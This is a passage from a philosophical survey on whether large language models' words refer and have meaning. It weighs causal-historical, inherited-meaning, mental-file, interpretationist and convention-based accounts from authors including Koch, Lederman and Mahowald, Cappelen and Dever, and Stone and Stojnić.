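The example of Izzy, who has known the world only through a text screen since birth, is supposed to make it easier to accept that LLMs belong to our speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has, amazingly, become part of it. I agree, but he differs from an LLM in ways that matter. He learned language by exchanging messages with people, while an LLM gets most of its language from texts that people wrote for one another. If you told Izzy the name of your new baby, he could ask after her a year later. Koch notes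 that users' messages aren't added to the training data of most current LLMs, so a name they pick up in one chat doesn't carry over to others.

Izzy's wants matter here too. If he had none, never began a conversation and only continued whatever text appeared on his screen in the most likely way, it would be much less obvious that he had joined a community. So the story shows that text can provide enough contact with a community, but it gives us little reason to think that producing fluent text is enough for membership.

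### Reference through training

Koch tries to explain reference without requiring intentions or community membership in any demanding sense. He assumes that LLMs have no mental states. In the human case, he distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. When they first learn a name, though, something has to connect their use of it to earlier uses. For people, that is usually an intention to use the name for whoever others use it for.

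Koch argues that training does for an LLM what the intention does for a speaker. Engineers build the model to keep using words as its training texts use them, so the names keep their reference. Kripke introduced his condition to exclude people who depart from the earlier use, like the aardvark's owner. A system built to preserve that use doesn't need the intention. Koch grants that this is only contingently true of LLMs, since someone could train a system to deviate.

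Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that Koch overlooks implicit intentions, which guide most of what we do, including walking and eating. If a woman mentioned "Barack Obama" several times and then said she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been talking about Obama. Yet she would meet Koch's condition for later uses, because she had no conflicting intention.

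Green also denies that LLMs use words in "just the same way" as their training texts. People call a beach ball red because they can see it, and they use words to apologise and to warn. But Koch's argument doesn't require LLMs to use words in all the ways people do. A woman blind from birth doesn't use "red" to report what she sees, yet her word stands for the same colour as everyone else's.

The more serious problem for Koch is that training preserves patterns of words, and preserves reference only where it accompanies those patterns. When a model invents the author of a non-existent article, it uses the name much as a real bibliography would, but the name may not trace back to any person. Continuing a pattern is therefore not sufficient for reference, though "Peano" may still keep its reference through training. Koch also needs the particular name to have come from earlier uses for a particular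 person.

Green instead appeals to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a "phatic act", which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, and his words would still mean that the dog barks. Since LLMs are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their standard meanings. His argument also covers logical words, which nobody introduced by pointing at something. If the training texts mention both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the name is ambiguous, but readers can usually tell from a mention of the four causes which man it stands for. Sometimes there will be no fact about which man is meant, and Green thinks the same is true when people use names.

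But grammar can't make Green's sentence mean that the dog barks, because another language could have the same grammar and use "mbwa" for cats. Presumably his sentence is Swahili because he got it from Swahili speakers. If so, his account relies on the history of words as much as Koch's does.

### Inherited meaning

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with copied text. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in every printed copy of the book, and on a photocopy of one page, even if the page blew into a faulty machine. Nobody has to intend the photocopied word to refer to him, because it is causally connected to a word that somebody meant. Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of meaning "derivative".

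LLMs mostly produce new sentences, however. Lederman and Mahowald compare two simpler programs:

- One picks single words at random from human texts and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy and keeps its reference. But if the row happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the arrangement is a fluke.
- The other takes that sentence from a human text and replaces the name. "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

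They argue that LLMs preserve something broader, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language. As a rough test, they ask whether a model trained on intelligible text would reliably produce intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. LLMs meet both conditions. LLM words therefore inherit meaning from human words, and the intelligibility of the training texts helps those words combine into meaningful sentences.

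Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against this test with their English\* case, since a model trained on English\* would produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that LLMs are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility.

I don't think this follows. Speakers of English\* understand their own texts, so each model is trained on intelligible text and produces text that is intelligible in its own community's language. The test was about training on gibberish, and English\* isn't gibberish. A photocopier would also produce identical pages from identical-looking English and English\* originals, yet each copy would mean what its original meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of their originals, so they can't treat identical behaviour as proof that no meaning was inherited.

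Their better objection involves a careless copyist. Someone who copies out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand may make mistakes so bad that the copy no longer preserves her meaning. An LLM rearranges far more than any copyist, and its "kiwi" draws on many earlier uses, some about fruit and some about birds, so it is unclear which of them it copies. One could answer that the internal states that led to the word also determined which earlier uses mattered most. Those states would then be part of the copying mechanism, whether or not they count as intentions. But supporting this answer would take evidence about how particular uses in the training texts affect particular outputs, which the experiments on word senses don't provide.

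### New names

Lederman and Mahowald raise a further problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight" and described someone involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody in the training data had used the name for him, so it could not have inherited that reference from the data.

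The example is less clear than they suggest, because much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died with Robespierre. If the name refers to only one of the men, something besides the description must determine which. Their other example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe the picture. The parts didn't exist before, so no earlier word could have referred to them.

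They consider whether human intentions could supply the reference, and find problems with each candidate:

- **Trainers.** Models that never received human feedback could probably do the task too.
- **Designers.** Two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced names that refer.
- **The person who writes the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt.
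- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but worry that it would also give meaning to things that have none.

The problem disappears if the model has intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to apply. We can predict when a friend will buy coffee from what she wants and believes, but saying that an apple wants to fall explains nothing that gravity doesn't already explain. If you tell an LLM that Lu is a professor of French history, it may output that Lu teaches students and reads French. Predicting this is far easier if you suppose that the model believes what you told it than if you work through its internal settings.

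Interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious. If it is true and LLMs meet its standard, they may have the intentions that Kripke required, and "Peano" would present no special difficulty either. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that LLMs have intentions. That evidence depends on the assumption that the new names refer, which a defender of the courtesy view would reject. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise on which most LLM text inherits its meaning but new names have no meaning. An LLM's "Peano" would then refer to Peano, but "Marion Starlight" would refer to nobody, even if a reader confidently guessed that it meant Robespierre.

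## Can reference be explained without human-like minds?

Kripke's chain runs from person to person, so whether an LLM can join it seems to depend on how much the LLM resembles a person. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, change the theory instead. They think externalism is the right starting point for AI systems because it doesn't make reference depend on what the user of a word knows. But philosophers built externalist theories on human cases, and the theories still contain human details, such as somebody perceiving a thing and naming it, and other people intending to use the name as she does. Cappelen and Dever ask what each detail contributes to reference, then look for something in an AI system that does the same.

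Mandelkern and Linzen apply Kripke's and Putnam's ideas largely unchanged, so they need to know whether an LLM belongs to a speech community. For Cappelen and Dever, an LLM's words could refer even if it doesn't, because belonging to a community may be only the human way of connecting to a word's earlier uses.

If a theory of reference is stripped of enough detail, it will imply that reference is everywhere. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a way to choose between versions of a theory, and they favour the one that would let interpreters gain the most knowledge from the system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give readers of LLM text similar advice, but only as a way to benefit from a pretence. They say it isn't clear to them why Cappelen and Dever's principle should show that the text really has a meaning. Their complaint is reasonable, because an interpretation's usefulness is a reason to adopt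 it but not obviously a reason to think it correct.

### "High risk"

The book's main example is a neural network that assesses loan applicants and outputs, for instance, "Lucie is high risk". Cappelen and Dever don't assume this means what it would mean if a bank manager had written it. Engineers could have had the network switch on a red light instead, and nobody would think the light's colour made it mean "high risk".

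When people first attach a word to a thing or property, they notice samples and decide what to call them. In the credit system, training can do this instead. Engineers supply the records of past borrowers, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs separate those who defaulted from those who repaid. Risky borrowers have thus helped shape how the system uses "high risk", although the network never intended to name anything. The engineers, who already used the phrase for such people, connect the system's output to the phrase's earlier history.

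An account like this allows the system to make mistakes. Suppose the network relies heavily on postcodes. If its "high risk" meant whatever triggers that output, the phrase would mean something like "lives in one of these postcodes", and the output would almost always be true. If the phrase is about risk, the output is false when the network applies it to a reliable borrower who lives in one of those postcodes.

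But Ostertag's oxygen problem arises here too. If most of the defaulters in the records lived in a few postcodes, those postcodes are as much a part of the training history as the risk is. Cappelen and Dever can answer with their principle about knowledge, because a bank can learn more from an imperfect guide to risk than from a perfect guide to postcodes, which it already has on the application form. But then the history doesn't fix the meaning by itself, and their answer depends on whether the principle is justified.

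### Names and files

Cappelen and Dever's account of names uses the idea of a mental file, a store of information that a person associates with a name. They hold that the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if some of the information is false. They propose that a machine can likewise denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the machine received in training. An LLM's training texts contain a great deal about Peano, most of which ultimately comes from his life and work, so its "Peano" can denote him.

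This differs from following the history of the word, as Luke's case shows. The name in the article he read goes back to Peano, but his only piece of information, that somebody proved a theorem in 1931, arguably goes back to Gödel. If the source of the information determined reference, Luke might be talking about Gödel. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this result by giving the name's history some weight too. The problem doesn't arise for someone who has read thousands of texts about Peano, or for an LLM trained on them.

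The book is about neural networks in general and came out before today's chatbots, but its account of names applies to chatbots fairly directly. Its account of "high risk" is harder to apply, because nobody gives an LLM a set of borrowers sorted by risk, and its training texts also use the phrase for pregnancies and investments. But an LLM learns from human uses of the phrase, whereas the credit system is connected to those uses only through its engineers' choice of a label.

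According to Mahant's review, *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human texts, then turns to how they get those contents. Ostertag could accept the premise, since he also thinks that LLM text seems meaningful, and reply that readers are responsible for the appearance. The book shows how an output might get a reference without a human-like mind behind it. Ruling out the courtesy view would also require a reason to prefer the book's explanation of why the text seems meaningful.

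### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Dever cannot rely on human details such as the intention to defer. In *Reference Without Deference* (2024), Cappelen and Deutsch argue that even people don't need that intention. They defend "pure externalism", the view that shared reference comes from causal and historical connections and requires no state of deference in the speaker.

Mandelkern and Linzen, like many philosophers, take from Putnam the view that ordinary speakers refer to beeches partly by deferring to experts. Part of Cappelen and Deutsch's reply is that Putnam never said this. He said that people can use the word "gold" without being able to recognise gold, as long as some members of their community can. It makes sense to ask a jeweller whether your ring is gold, but relying on a jeweller for information doesn't mean that the jeweller determines what your word refers to.

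They also doubt that anyone can say who the relevant experts are. The best specialists on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and have never heard the English word. Others may speak English but misunderstand "arthritis" because they work in Latin terms. Counting only the specialists who use the English word correctly presupposes that it already has a correct use, so the specialists can't be what determines it.

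Finally, people can defer to the wrong person. Someone who rejects conventional medicine may defer to a religious guru as the authority on arthritis, yet "arthritis" still refers to arthritis when she uses it. Kripke used this kind of argument to show that speakers needn't have true beliefs about what they name. Cappelen and Deutsch think externalists who accept it for beliefs should accept it for deference too.

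The guru example works well against the idea that reference requires deference to experts. It is less effective against Kripke's condition, which requires only that people intend to keep a word's existing reference. The guru's follower presumably does intend to use "arthritis" as other English speakers do. Cappelen and Deutsch say that counterexamples of the same kind refute Kripke's condition too. Such a counterexample would need a speaker who refers without even an implicit intention to go along with others, but philosophers who believe in implicit intentions will tend to attribute this one to any fluent speaker.

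In 2025, Ostertag mentioned Cappelen and Deutsch's view as a way to conclude that LLM words refer, but he called the possibility a big "if" and didn't go through their arguments. He says very little against Cappelen and Dever directly, so the most detailed criticism of their book comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

### Which Muhammad?

Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an LLM has just one vector for the name, shaped by all the Muhammads in its training texts. If none of them is the dominant source, the name has no referent. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, the name would refer to him whenever the model produced it, even in a reply giving a different Muhammad his credit score.

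As with "bat", a model has only one *input* vector for the name, and the later vectors vary with context. Cappelen and Dever reply that the requirement of a dominant source applies to files of information rather than names, and someone who knows three Muhammads can keep three files. They add that counting doesn't settle which source is dominant, so the boxer isn't dominant just because he appears most often. A causal link also counts only if it can provide knowledge of the object, and the boxer's career provides no knowledge of a stranger's loan repayments.

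The reply works if an LLM has something like separate files. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it does, as they deny that LLMs have concepts. The binding vectors mentioned earlier, which link people to their attributes, are some evidence for such files, but they keep people apart only within the current text. Cappelen and Dever's principle also covers only information received in training, whereas the customer's credit details reach the model when somebody uses it. The principle gives a sufficient condition for denoting something, so a similar principle could cover later information, and a theory of chatbots would need one.

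Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that being caused by a thing is not the same as representing it, since most effects don't stand for anything. Requiring that the causal link provide knowledge excludes many of these effects, but not enough. A detective can learn from fingerprints who held a glass, yet the fingerprints don't refer to that person.

The book's best answer to this is in its discussion of predication, which is applying "high risk" to Lucie rather than merely listing her name next to the phrase. Cappelen and Dever appeal to function, or what a system's states are there to do. Fingerprints don't have the function of keeping track of people, but a credit system's outputs do have the function of classifying applicants. This is a good answer for a system with one narrow job. It is harder to apply to a chatbot because, as with Wheeler's account, we can't tell from a general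 purpose such as answering questions what each word in the answer stands for.

### Alien contents and whole hogs

Once a theory of meaning drops its human features, we may no longer have a reason to expect an AI system's words to have human meanings. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It classifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of this factor. The factor may be a disease we could name, or it may be something no human language has a word for.

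They extend the warning to language models. GPT-3's output has the syntax of English, but they write that this "is no guarantee of semantic form", and they leave open whether GPT-3 means anything. This fits poorly with the simple idea that an LLM's words inherit their usual meanings from the training texts. On their view, the claim that an LLM's English words have their English meanings needs an argument.

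By 2025, Cappelen and Dever had become much bolder. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that LLMs such as ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They set consciousness aside. They begin with what such systems evidently do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than with a theory of mind or the details of the computation. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief, so someone who accepts that LLMs do these things should also accept that they have such mental states. When critics object that LLMs lack something, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that LLMs have it or that thinking doesn't require it.

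If they are right, an LLM can meet Kripke's condition in the ordinary way, by intending to use "Peano" to refer to Peano. But a defender of the courtesy view would dispute the starting point, because on that view people who say "ChatGPT answered my question" are already pretending that there is a speaker. Stone and Stojnić ask what communicative intentions could be if ChatGPT has them, and where exactly Grice went wrong about them. They find that Cappelen and Dever leave both questions unexplored.

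### Convention instead of intention

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Ostertag denies that chatbot text is meaningful, at least in the way human text is. Cappelen and Dever now say that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions, even for people.

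In Stone and Stojnić's main example, Dr X wants a nurse to give a patient called Mary her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped at four, an hour ago. The nurse therefore gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed Dr X's instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that his words, like the text message that reached the wrong person, had a public content that he didn't intend.

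Slips of the tongue are closer to the disputed case, because the speaker doesn't choose the word. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead of "cats". Her statement is false, and she loses the point even if everybody realises she slipped. The word "rats" still means rats, even though she never intended to use it.

Stone and Stojnić explain this by how people produce speech. An idea activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the process selects the most active one. Usually that is the right word, but somebody who wants "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat". On their account, the word a person has said is the one this process selected. Earlier uses connect that entry to the word's original coining, and the conventions of the language supply its meaning.

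They think that LLMs select words in a relevantly similar way. In training, some occurrences of "racket" help predict words like "tennis" and "serve", and others help predict "din" and "banging". The model's vectors for the two kinds of occurrence gradually move apart, until the model has in effect learned two words. The experiments on ambiguous words described earlier don't settle how well this account fits current models.

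If Stone and Stojnić's account is right, it fills a gap in the idea that LLM text inherits its meaning by explaining how the usual senses of words get attached to a sentence that nobody composed. It also covers the case of Sita, who thought the object in the window was an animal when she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. Stone and Stojnić can agree that she was talking about an animal, but they attribute this to the word her speech process selected.

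Stone and Stojnić also give a new explanation of Kripke's example of the aardvark named "Napoleon". They say that the owner has coined a second word with the same spelling, so explaining why it doesn't refer to the emperor doesn't require an intention condition. One may ask what makes this a new word rather than a strange use of the old one, if not the owner's decision. Stone and Stojnić answer that the circumstances in which someone introduces a name, together with the rules of conversation, determine what it refers to.

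Stone and Stojnić apply this to "Marion Starlight", the name GPT-4 invented for a French revolutionary. They hold that if a friend produced the same text while thinking of Paul Barras, whose life she had misremembered, the text would still be about Robespierre because it fits him. This removes the argument that GPT-4 must have had an intention. But it doesn't settle whether the text is about Robespierre or Saint-Just, whom much of the description also fits. We would normally use a friend's intention to choose between them.

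Words like "she" and "that" are harder to explain because their reference changes from one occasion to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine their reference too. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it odd, apparently because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. *Discourse and method* (2019) disputes the earlier version of this theory, arguing that the theory hides the contribution of the wider situation instead of eliminating it. Even if that is correct, the wider situation need not include an intention. For Dr X's instruction, it could consist of who was in Room 9 and what time it was.

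Stone and Stojnić can therefore explain machines without a special theory, but only by adopting an unorthodox theory for people. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, since Ostertag could say that the outputs are moves because the people at the board treat them as moves, which is very close to meaning by courtesy.

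### Calling a chatbot's output false

Stone and Stojnić argue that calling an output false presupposes that it has a meaning, and they extend this point to other criticisms of chatbots. Complaints about made-up references imply that a better output could have referred to a real source, and readers have to know what a text means to know whether it is flattering.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the text is false or flattering only within the reader's pretence. Stone and Stojnić worry that talking this way about chatbots might lead someone to say that human meaning also depends on the reader. That doesn't follow, because human writers have intentions that readers can get right or wrong.

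Misreading is a harder test. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Take one tablet every two days" and a patient takes two tablets every day. If the instruction was correct, we would blame the patient, not the chatbot. But if the text has only the meaning its reader gives it, she seems to have understood it correctly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye even accept that someone who chose the wrong sense of "bat" wouldn't strictly have misunderstood the chatbot.

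They can still say that the patient pretended badly. Competent speakers of English don't use those words to recommend two tablets a day, so the pretence has rules and she broke them. With this addition, the courtesy view can explain criticism of chatbots about as well as Stone and Stojnić can. But the rules come from the conventions of English, and the reader's generosity no longer explains much.

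The courtesy view explains even less when there is no reader. A program might compare a chatbot's output with a medical database and delete a wrong dose before anyone sees it. The engineers would naturally say that the program had caught a false statement. A defender of the courtesy view has to say that the statement would have been false if someone had read it in the usual way. That answer is possible, but it makes the content depend on how English speakers would read the words, whether or not anyone does, which is hard to distinguish from the public meaning that Stone and Stojnić describe.
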